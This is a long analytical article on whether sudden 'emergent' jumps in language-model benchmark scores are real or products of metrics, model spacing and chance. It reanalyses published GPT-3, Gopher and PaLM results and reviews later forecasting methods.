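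Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit using token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. On exact match, both tasks showed the familiar late rise when the answer had four or five digits. On token edit distance, scores for the same outputs improved steadily with model size. After they generated more test problems, every model also scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, so all three predictions were about right.

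The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes how much this proves. It points out that some of the "smooth" curves are visibly irregular, and that Schaeffer and colleagues judged by eye how well the curves matched their formula, without error bounds or statistical tests. It also argues that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. For example, 4,237 + 5,487 = 9,724, and an answer of 2,724 is wrong by 7,000 but needs only one correction.

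That last objection is only partly relevant. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to know whether the models were getting more tokens right, and edit distance measures that reasonably well. But the objection does show that partial credit can reward answers of no practical use.

The survey's point about the vertical axis is stronger. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted exact match on an ordinary scale when showing the jump and on a logarithmic scale when showing that better statistics remove it. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. The second plot is good evidence that the small models were improving, but the steep rise in exact match is still in the data.

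Another weakness is the choice of models. The GPT-3 paper included a 13B model, but Schaeffer and colleagues had no model between 6.7B and 175B, a 26-fold gap. Much of the rise in exact match falls inside that gap, and their curve looks smooth there partly because a straight line joins the two points.

### Which BIG-bench scores produce jumps

PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues could not rescore their outputs and used published BIG-bench results instead. They reasoned that jumps should appear under every reasonable metric if they reflect real changes in the models, but mostly under a few strict metrics if they come from measurement.

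"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" calculated breakthroughness, the BIG-bench measure of how much of a model family's improvement with scale comes in a single jump, for each combination of task, metric and model family. At most 5 of the 39 metrics examined showed any possible emergence. In Jason Wei's hand-labelled list, which the paper also checked, emergent abilities appeared under only 4 metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities.

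These numbers are hard to interpret. If most BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. To judge the 92%, a reader would also need to know what share of the tasks that improved smoothly use the same metrics.

The count of 5 also depends on the cut-off. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues required a breakthroughness above 100, but scores between 20 and 100 could reasonably count as well. In the survey's example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which most people would call a jump. Their breakthroughness is only 8.5, below even the survey's lower cut-off of 20, so the measure itself seems unreliable when a family has few models.

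Schaeffer and colleagues then looked up the Brier scores for tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, and found that the jumps disappeared. This is a more direct test than counting metrics, because the tasks and models stay the same. According to the survey, however, the test covered only three tasks, and one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had not shown a jump in accuracy.

Wei and colleagues had earlier replied that jumps on three free-answer tasks remained after rescoring with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT. In an appendix to their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that BLEU and one version of ROUGE are themselves sharp. BLEU checks how many single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words match the correct text, then combines the four results so that the score is zero if any one of them is zero. A perfect three-word answer can therefore score zero, because it contains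 no run of four. In simulations, both metrics fell steeply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for instance from 5% to 10%.

This weakens the reply from Wei and colleagues but doesn't refute it, because the objection doesn't cover BLEURT, and the loss on those three tasks also began to fall faster at about the model size where the scores began to rise sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some jumps may be due to luck, because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family to search. They put the number of combinations in BIG-bench at about a million, although the figures they multiply (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) come to 88,000. That is still enough that some jumps could appear by chance. Luck is a better explanation for isolated entries on a long list than for GPT-3's addition scores, which rose by far more than sampling error.

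### Making jumps in vision models

In their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce jumps on purpose. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt new abilities in them.

One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it. As the networks grew, the average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues then replaced the average error with the share of images whose error was below a fixed cut-off. For certain cut-offs, the larger networks suddenly seemed able to rebuild images.

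The other experiments imitated exact match. Networks of different sizes learned to classify handwritten digits or characters, and their accuracy on single images rose smoothly with size. When a network had to classify several images correctly to earn any credit, scores stayed low and then rose sharply. The digit experiment required up to ten correct answers in a row.

These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump when the underlying progress is smooth, but they can't show that scoring created the jumps in GPT-3, Gopher or PaLM. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their rules and cut-offs to produce jumps, whereas Brown and colleagues marked sums as right or wrong because that is the normal way to mark them.

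### What Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim

Schaeffer and colleagues write in their limitations section that nothing in their paper should lead readers to think that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They argue only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities" appear to be mirages. They accept that some abilities might really appear abruptly, for example if the power law for the loss itself has a break in it, while other apparent jumps come from the metric.

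"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" became more careful in its wording between versions. A caption in the May 2023 preprint says that the researcher's chosen metrics "created" emergent abilities. The conference version says instead that the choice of metrics can explain these abilities, and that they don't require fundamental changes in the models.

Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, put the case more boldly to the public in a 2023 news article, *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*. The article concluded that people need not worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI as capable as people at every kind of task. It quoted Schaeffer as saying, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

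None of the three tests supports that forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues scored existing language models or trained small image models, and they never predicted what a larger language model would do. The paper also didn't examine dangerous abilities.

Later researchers have mostly kept to the modest version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that some jumps remain under a continuous metric, the Brier score. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the dispute over metrics misses the main issue. He takes that to be how simple components inside a network combine to produce new behaviour, which is a separate question from whether a test score will surprise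 a developer.

### When only the whole answer counts

The most common reply is to accept much of the argument about metrics. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei agrees that some jumps become smooth under another score, but says exact match is often the score people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. He adds that benchmarks guide what researchers work on, so they should measure the behaviour people want.

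The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a similar point with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Both measurements are accurate, and in a hurdle race the second matters more.

The point is strongest for tasks with many steps, where one mistake can ruin the result. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the model can't recover from an error. At 95% accuracy per step, it completes the task correctly 0.6% of the time. At 99% it does so 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. A chart of accuracy per step would show a gain of less than five points, even though the model went from useless to fairly dependable at the whole task.

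Usefulness can be a matter of degree. A translation with one clumsy phrase is still worth having, and a nearly correct program may save a programmer time. Schaeffer and colleagues recognise that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no study of whether human judgement has sharp thresholds.

On arithmetic, the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. A gradual rise in per-token accuracy can produce a steep rise in exact match, and the steep rise can still matter to users. The two sides still dispute whether anyone could have used the gradual score to predict the jump. If a developer could measure p in small models, extend its trend and raise it to the power k, the jump in exact match would be no surprise. Wei agrees that a smooth substitute metric like this would be very valuable, but when he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that such a metric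 could predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

According to the blog post, this may be hard because people don't know how to break many real tasks into simple parts until somebody has solved them, so they can't measure p or raise it to the power k. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a related criticism in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. She thought the abilities were still unpredictable in the sense that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which metrics would show an abrupt improvement, or when.

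Schaeffer's later work supports this for multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and measured, question by question, how closely different scores followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. When they rescaled the probabilities over the available options, that share fell to about 40%, and it was lower still for accuracy.

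The Brier score, which had smoothed LaMDA's curves in the 2023 paper, did not restore the lost correlation. Like accuracy, it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, and these varied widely even when the probability of the right answer was the same. Forecasting a multiple-choice score therefore requires predicting how a larger model will distribute probability among the wrong options, as well as how much it will give to the right one.

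## Whether the papers' own jumps survive a second look

If the jumps come from measurement, correcting the measurement should shrink them in the original results too. The published scores are enough to correct for both the uneven spacing of model sizes and the all-or-nothing marking of arithmetic answers.

### Steps of unequal length

The largest GPT-3 model was about 13 times the size of the next largest. The ratio was about 39 for Gopher and 9 for PaLM. Gaps this large can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump when neighbouring models are compared. If a score gained exactly 10 points with every tenfold increase in size, it would rise about 3 points between GPT-3's 6.7B and 13B models and about 11 points between 13B and 175B.

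Dividing the length of the last step by the length of the step before it, both on a logarithmic axis, corrects for this. The result is 3.9 for GPT-3, 2.3 for Gopher and 1.06 for PaLM. The curve has steepened only if the last gain is more than that many times the previous gain. The table shows this test for seven results, with gains in percentage points.

| Family and task | Previous gain | Last gain | Last ÷ previous | Same, corrected for spacing |
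|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, three-digit addition | 7.5 | 72.0 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3, two-digit multiplication | 0.95 | 22.2 | 23 | 5.9 |
| GPT-3, two-digit addition | 43.6 | 44.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3, removing symbols | 16.3 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Gopher, MMLU | 2.2 | 30.5 | 14 | 6.1 |
| Gopher, RACE-h | 4.6 | 41.0 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Gopher, General Knowledge | 16.7 | 40.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

A 1 in the last column means a steady climb. The spacing between model sizes therefore explains the apparent leap on General Knowledge, and the climb had slowed by the last step on two of the GPT-3 tasks. The climb still steepens on three-digit addition, MMLU and RACE-h after correcting for spacing. It probably steepens on multiplication too, but the 5.9 there is unreliable because the previous gain was about as large as the sampling error.

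PaLM's three model sizes (8B, 62B and 540B parameters) are almost evenly spaced on a log scale, so spacing can't explain its jumps. Where a score stayed flat from 8B to 62B and then rose steeply at 540B, performance did start improving faster with scale, unless noise made the first part look flat.

The correction can't show how accuracy changed between GPT-3's two largest models. On three-digit addition, a smooth S-shaped curve through their scores would put a 48B model, halfway between the two in size on a logarithmic axis, at about 38%. If the change was sudden, the 48B model would probably score close to one of the two, near 8% or near 80%. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 48B model would have taken roughly a quarter of the compute used to train the 175B model.

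### GPT-3's addition, digit by digit

If the digits are independent, the exact-match score is p^k, where p is the accuracy per digit and k is the number of digits. The implied accuracy per digit for a three-digit answer is therefore the cube root of the score. The second row below shows the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that accuracy.

| | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
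|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied accuracy per digit | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Implied loss per digit | 2.17 | 1.80 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 1.63 | 1.57 | 0.83 | 0.07 |

(The 13B figure is 0.43 if one starts from the rounded score of 8% that Ganguli and colleagues used.)

The smallest model's implied per-digit accuracy is about one in ten, the same as random guessing. From there to 6.7B, it rises by only 0.05 per tenfold increase in model size. It then rises at a rate of 0.80 per tenfold increase between 6.7B and 13B, and 0.44 between 13B and 175B. The steepest rise in per-digit accuracy therefore comes one step earlier than the steepest rise in exact match, which comes at the largest model.

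The implied loss follows a simpler pattern. Up to 6.7B, each tenfold increase in size cuts it by about 17%, close to the 16% that Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives for ordinary text. That match may be a coincidence, since the scores for those models come from between 3 and 18 correct answers out of 2,000. Beyond 6.7B, each tenfold increase cuts the loss about ninefold, at nearly the same rate from 6.7B to 13B as from 13B to 175B. The sharp rise at 175B therefore continues a change that began between 6.7B and 13B, and exact-match scoring didn't create that change.

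These per-digit estimates assume that every sum has three digits and that GPT-3 writes them one at a time. About half of the sums have four digits, but the first of those is always 1, and using four digits instead of three leaves the pattern much the same. GPT-3 also writes in tokens, which can each hold several digits. If a whole answer fitted in one token, there would be no per-digit accuracy to recover and the original jump would stand.

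Independence is the most doubtful assumption. A model that failed to carry might get the last digit right every time and the middle digit wrong every time. It would then score zero on exact match despite getting most of the digits right. Without assuming independence, a score of 8.4% is compatible with an average accuracy per digit anywhere from 8% to 69%. At 6.7B the range is 1% to 67%, so the small models could in principle have been making progress that doesn't show up in the score or its cube root.

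Only the models' actual answers can narrow that range. Schaeffer and colleagues examined some, but they had none from the 13B model, where the implied loss first drops sharply.

### Gopher's reading scores

Gopher answered RACE questions with a single letter, so answer length cannot explain the rise from 31% to 72%. If the rise is an artifact of measurement, it must come from the threshold in multiple choice or from the way DeepMind presented the options.

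The threshold alone is not a convincing explanation, because RACE passages vary in difficulty and the questions would probably cross it at different model sizes. DeepMind also found that Gopher's probabilities on RACE-h matched how often it was right reasonably well, with slight overconfidence. If a model is right 71.6% of the time and its confidence matches its accuracy, it must give the correct letter an average probability of at least 0.51 (0.716 squared), twice the 0.25 of an even guess. Gopher's continuous score must therefore have been well above chance too.

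A continuous score would smooth the curve only if the smaller models already put a fair amount of probability on the right letter, but usually a little more on a wrong one. This remains possible, because DeepMind reported the calibration result only for Gopher.

The way the questions were presented is a more likely explanation for the jump. The gap between Gopher and the smaller models narrowed when DeepMind hid the answer options, so part of the published jump depends on the format.

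To settle the case, we would need the probability that each of the six models gave to the correct option on each question, under both ways of presenting the options. It would also help to run a control test in the same lettered format, with questions so easy that any failure must come from matching answers to letters. If the 7.1B model failed the control, much of the jump would be due to the format, but if it passed and still scored 31% on RACE, the jump would be due to better reading. Testing one or two models between 7.1B and 280B would show how abrupt the jump was.

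### Scores plotted against loss

Later researchers could control how their models were trained, which outsiders could not do with Gopher. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of them, with 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They trained another 28, with 300M to 6B parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

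"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" plotted scores on 12 tasks against each model's loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss got about the same score, whether they were small models trained for a long time or large ones trained briefly. On eight tasks, including TriviaQA, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb.

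The threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer stayed flat and then rose at the same point as accuracy. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options 25%. A model with a worse score can reach 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers. This might also explain some of the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA, if the small models scored worse than an even guess.

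The new results are the best evidence that some of the flat stretches in the original papers were truly flat. Gopher's smaller models scored 26% to 30% on MMLU, and the new results suggest that a finer metric might not have revealed much more progress. But scores climbed gradually past the threshold, so the curve bends there rather than jumping. The researchers reported no continuous metric for GSM8K, so exact match could still be hiding earlier progress.

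Du and colleagues used the result to revise the definition in Wei and colleagues. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Writing L for loss and η for the threshold, they describe performance above chance as

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as L falls. When the amount of training text is fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N through L = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α. Here L∞ is the floor that loss cannot go below, and N₀ and α are constants. The threshold in loss then becomes a threshold in size:

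N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

If all the models in a family were trained on the same amount of text, as they were for GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, their scores would therefore stay flat up to some size and improve beyond it. Training on more text would lower the loss at every size, so scores would start to improve at a smaller size. This fits the results of LLaMA, a later family from Meta, whose 13B model outscored the 175B GPT-3 on MMLU.

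The figure of 2.2 does not apply to GPT-3 or Gopher, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer splits it into tokens. The researchers also had no firm explanation for why exam questions and mathematics problems share a threshold. They guessed that these tasks were harder than the other eight.

RACE was among the eight tasks that improved steadily. Like MMLU, it used multiple-choice questions with worked examples in the prompt, and the smooth trend held even for models with 6B parameters or fewer, trained on no more than 500 billion tokens. Performance on RACE therefore doesn't have to jump at hundreds of billions of parameters. Gopher's 7.1B model, trained on 300 billion tokens, was barely above chance. Differences in training text, model design or prompt could explain the contrast, but the published results don't separate their effects.

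### Training the same model many times

A scaling curve usually has one model at each size, so it doesn't show how much scores vary by chance in training. In the long-addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score of all 200 models at each size rose more smoothly.

The first successes also appeared abruptly. In models of fixed width, no run learned a general method with fewer than three layers, but a group of runs did at three. When the models were widened instead, a group of successes first appeared at two attention heads per layer. (A head is one of the parallel units that combine information from different tokens.) Most runs didn't succeed until the models were well past these sizes. A flat score from a single small model may therefore mean either that a model of that size can't learn the task or only that this run didn't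 learn it.

The same researchers also tested a rule of English grammar by training models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong one, which moves the first auxiliary. The two rules produce different questions from test sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Most of the 80 three-layer models scored around 70%, a sign that they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and a few scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

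On MMLU, the partly reset 0.5B models split into two groups when a tenth of their new training data was exam questions. The 1.5B models reached chance or better every time on the same mixture. Zhao and colleagues found the split both in accuracy and in the loss on the exam questions, but the distribution of overall training loss across the models had a single smooth peak.

That result is hard to reconcile with the finding that models with equal loss get equal scores. Both may hold if overall loss predicts narrow skills poorly but predicts broad benchmarks well once a model can handle the format. Nobody has yet trained enough copies of a large model to check.

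A model's score can jump suddenly even if its chance of learning a method rises gradually with size. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model scores 85% if it learns the method and 5% if it doesn't, and that its chance of learning it is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. Averaged over many runs, the scores would rise fairly evenly, from 13% to 29%, 53% and 77%. A developer who trains only one model per size wouldn't see those averages. About 71% of the time, the smaller models would all fail and the larger ones would all succeed, so the curve would show a single leap of 80 points. In another 25% of cases, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded. The leap is real in that the models on either side of it have very different abilities, but the size at which it appears is partly luck.

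### What changes inside the model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such splits in Pythia, an openly available family of language models. They studied five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters, with ten random seeds at each size and 154 saved versions from each training run. The tasks were elementary: repeating a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two named people received something.

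Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, but all ten models did at 160M and at 410M. Larger models tended to learn it earlier, though the timing varied a good deal between seeds. In each successful run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. Probability is a continuous metric, so exact-match scoring can't be responsible for this jump.

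The rise coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next prediction. To repeat a string, for example, one attention head had to pick out the previous token and another had to find the matching place in the earlier copy. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the rise and inserted them into the version saved just before it, changing nothing else. This recovered most of the improvement, which is much stronger evidence that the change in attention drove the rise than the timing alone.

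Further experiments on artificial data explained why such patterns might take so long to learn. In one of them, a model had to predict a row of coloured cells, each of which depended on a few neighbours in the previous row. The rule was equally simple however long the row was, but learning slowed as rows got longer, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right cells, the models learned almost immediately. Models with more attention heads also did better, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern.

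These sudden changes happen during training, whereas the jumps in the three papers are between finished models of different sizes. Sudden changes in training can produce jumps between sizes if all the models train on the same number of tokens. Every GPT-3 model trained on 300 billion. If larger models tend to learn a pattern sooner, the smaller ones will stop training before they learn it and the larger ones after, so a chart of the finished models will show a jump.

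Each task in the main experiments, however, was a single prompt. When the string-repetition task was tested with several prompts, the rise came at a different time for each, even within one model. The sets of important heads also overlapped only partly, by 23% on average in the 410M models, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A benchmark score averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, and if a model learns each one suddenly but at a different time, the average could rise quite smoothly. Sudden learning on single prompts is therefore not enough to explain a sudden rise on MMLU or RACE, unless many questions depend on the model learning the same thing.

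### From small models to GPT-3

Baherwani and colleagues limit their claims about language models to sizes below 1B and call it an open question whether larger models and more sophisticated abilities behave the same way. The 13B GPT-3 model is more than 30 times the size of their largest model, and the 175B model more than 400 times. The addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues used models that fit on a single graphics card and learned only addition. Together, the studies show that sudden, partly random learning can happen and can still appear under a continuous metric, but they don't show how often it happens in large models trained on general text.

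On MMLU, three smaller GPT-3 models and three smaller Gopher models all scored between 25% and 30%. If each of the six had had a 30% chance of learning whatever the benchmark requires, all six would have failed only about 12% of the time. At a 50% chance, that falls to less than 2%. This suggests that the chance at those sizes was probably low, and that luck alone is unlikely to explain why scores in both families rose only at the largest model.

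Three-digit addition also looks less like a matter of chance because the 13B model seems to have partly learned the skill, rather than clearly succeeding or failing. It scored 8.4%, well above the smaller models, and solved 73% of two-digit sums with one example in the prompt. Still, with only one run, we can't rule out that another 13B model, trained with a different seed, would have scored 40% or 1%.

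No one is likely to train a model the size of Gopher ten times to answer this question. Training GPT-3's 13B model ten times is more practical. It would take about three-quarters of the compute OpenAI used for the 175B model, and the scores would show whether the original 13B score, just before the jump, was typical or due to chance.

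## Whether the gains could have been forecast

Researchers can usually find a smooth curve that fits scores they already have. Forecasting a jump is harder, because they have to predict a score before anyone has tested the larger model. Many studies do something in between. They set aside the larger models' scores, fit a trend to the smaller models' scores and check how well it predicts the rest. This is a stricter test of a formula than fitting every score at once, but researchers who have already seen the larger models' scores can still end up choosing a formula that fits them.

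### PaLM on curves drawn for GPT-3

*PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), a forum post, made an early comparison of PaLM's scores with extrapolations its author had published more than a year before. The author had used GPT-3's scores to fit S-shaped curves, one for each group of benchmarks, that related scores to the model's loss. When Google announced PaLM, the author added its scores to the chart without refitting the curves.

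On average, PaLM's scores were almost exactly on the trend, as were its scores on reading and common-sense tasks. It scored above the trend on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests that includes RTE and Word-in-Context, and below it on question answering and sentence completion. Scores on ANLI, where GPT-3 had barely beaten chance, rose a great deal, but the author thought this was unsurprising given an S-curve.

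The author put little weight on the average because the benchmarks were weighted arbitrarily. Two years of better training methods should also have lifted PaLM above the old trend, so merely matching it could be seen as mildly disappointing. Google had not published PaLM's loss, so the author inferred it from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law. GPT-3's loss was slightly higher than that law implied. If PaLM's was too, the trend would have predicted lower scores for it, and its actual results would look better by comparison.

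The post suggests that someone could have forecast PaLM's overall progress from GPT-3's. It offers little evidence about PaLM's jumps on BIG-bench, because its chart used the benchmarks from the GPT-3 paper. One commenter wrote that PaLM's "capability-spikes" were no surprise to anyone paying attention, but expecting some spikes is much easier than predicting which tasks will show them.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

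OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts that the company made before it had the results. The first was for loss. OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute and c is a floor on the loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this formula to predict the model's final loss on the company's own computer code, which was not in the training text. The prediction was very accurate.

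The second forecast was for HumanEval, a benchmark that asks models to write short Python functions. OpenAI measured the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, in models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It found that, averaged over a set of problems,

−log(pass rate) ≈ αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. As an invented example, suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side for some problem. A pass rate of 1% would then rise to 10%, 32% and 56% over three such increases. With one attempt per problem, the smallest model would seem unable to do the task. With thousands of attempts, a tester could measure the 1% and forecast the steep rise.

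OpenAI registered its forecasts of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval before training ended, using only information available before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, the main exception being the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected.

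This shows that a developer can forecast a useful ability, not only loss, across a thousandfold range of compute. But the formula covered only problems that every model could solve at least once, given enough attempts. OpenAI left out the hardest problems, where a jump from zero is most likely. Outsiders also can't check the compute ratios, because the company didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

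In the same section, OpenAI admits that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". Its example is Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest for finding tests on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether taking a bet was the right decision given the odds, even when the outcome suggests otherwise. Accuracy had fallen with size in earlier models, so extrapolating from their scores would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

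OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training text and left the benchmark out of its results, so GPT-4 could not be used to test the BIG-bench jumps.

### Fine-tuning small models to bring a rise forward

OpenAI's method works only if small models occasionally succeed. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder case in which all the available models score at or near chance. The researchers fine-tuned these models, training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss, meaning when they were weaker overall, than models that only saw a few examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples allowed still weaker models to beat chance.

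They described the score with a flat line that turns upward at a threshold:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

Here L is the model's loss, B is the score before the rise, A is the steepness of the rise and E is the loss at which it starts. The threshold depends on D, the number of examples used in fine-tuning:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fitted k, α and C to models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt to predict the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should start to improve.

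Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an openly available family of models. They fitted the formulas to versions of the 3B model saved during training, then checked the predictions against the 7B and 13B models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then withheld the later versions of the 3B model to see how early a prediction would work. They could predict the start of the rise from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

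That range is too short to cover the jumps in the three original papers, where the largest model used at least 9 times as much compute as the next largest. The method also predicts where a score starts to rise but not how high it will go. And the researchers compared two versions of the formula for E on the same four benchmarks, so hindsight may have improved the predictions a little.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast without knowing the answer. On APPS, a difficult coding benchmark, the 70B model in Meta's Llama 2 family solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the score would start to rise at about 325B parameters, with a range of 250B to 500B, but had no larger Llama 2 model to check this on. The predicted threshold was a loss only 0.15 below the 70B model's. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss, which they would have counted as a success, could put the predicted size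 off by more than a factor of two.

### Trends across many public models

Trends are hard to see within a single model family because it has only a few models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) pooled 77 public models from 21 families. It found that three numbers per model could account for about 97% of the variation in scores on a set of standard benchmarks. The first number, which amounts to general ability, accounted for nearly 80% alone.

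Within each family, these numbers rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much ability they gained from the same compute. To predict a score p on some other task, the researchers used

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three numbers and the other letters are constants fitted for each task. The left-hand side turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line.

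Ruan and colleagues tried to forecast scores on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted curves to the scores of weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. Scores on all four tasks followed smooth S-curves, and the weaker models' scores were often enough to predict where the steep rise would come, even when they were only slightly above chance. Predictions from compute alone were much less accurate.

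For most tasks, the weaker group included models trained with up to 8.4 × 10²² operations, about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. The researchers had to lower this limit for the two arithmetic tasks because so many of those models were nearly perfect that the forecast would have been trivial. GPT-3 had scored only 29% on two-digit multiplication, so the compute a model needed for arithmetic had fallen considerably by 2024.

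Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and promised to check them against later models. By September they had checked 20, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that the predictions for the four tasks had held up. This is better evidence than a test on models whose scores they already knew.

The researchers need a new model's scores on the standard benchmarks to place it on the curve, so they are predicting one test result from others after the model has been trained. To forecast the result before training, a developer would first have to predict the model's general ability from its compute, which adds error. OpenAI, DeepMind and Google also had no comparable collection of public models to learn from when they trained GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM.

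### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast

A model's pass rate on a coding problem depends only on how likely it is to write a working program, but to get a multiple-choice question right, it must give the correct answer more probability than each of the wrong options listed. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that as compute grows, models typically put more probability on the wrong options as well as the right one, perhaps because they learn what a plausible answer looks like.

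Suppose, using invented figures, that a small model answering a two-option question gives the right option a probability of 1% and the wrong one 0.8%, with the rest spread over words that aren't options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The right option is now four times as probable, but the larger model gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong option a higher probability. Someone who had forecast the 4% exactly could still have wrongly expected the larger model to answer correctly.

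Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem. Random errors cancel out in an average if they push the score up as often as down. But when probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either option's probability was close to that of the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, though they did not know whether anyone could extrapolate such trends.

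MMLU and RACE, where Gopher made its largest gains, are multiple-choice tests. DeepMind could not have forecast Gopher's scores on them just by tracking the probability of the right answer in its smaller models. The Hypermind forecasters did not need these probabilities because they judged the field's overall progress on MMLU.

### Methods from 2026

Simple curves fail to predict how scores change with scale on many tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Lourie and other researchers that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On other tasks, scores may rise only at larger scales, fall as scale increases, or fall and then recover.

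Poorly tuned small models can also hide a real trend, which makes even loss hard to forecast. In the 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4M to 34M parameters under many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They saw no scaling law when they used only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but with 256 they could accurately predict the loss of a 268M model. They warn, however, that small errors compound in extrapolations from models this small.

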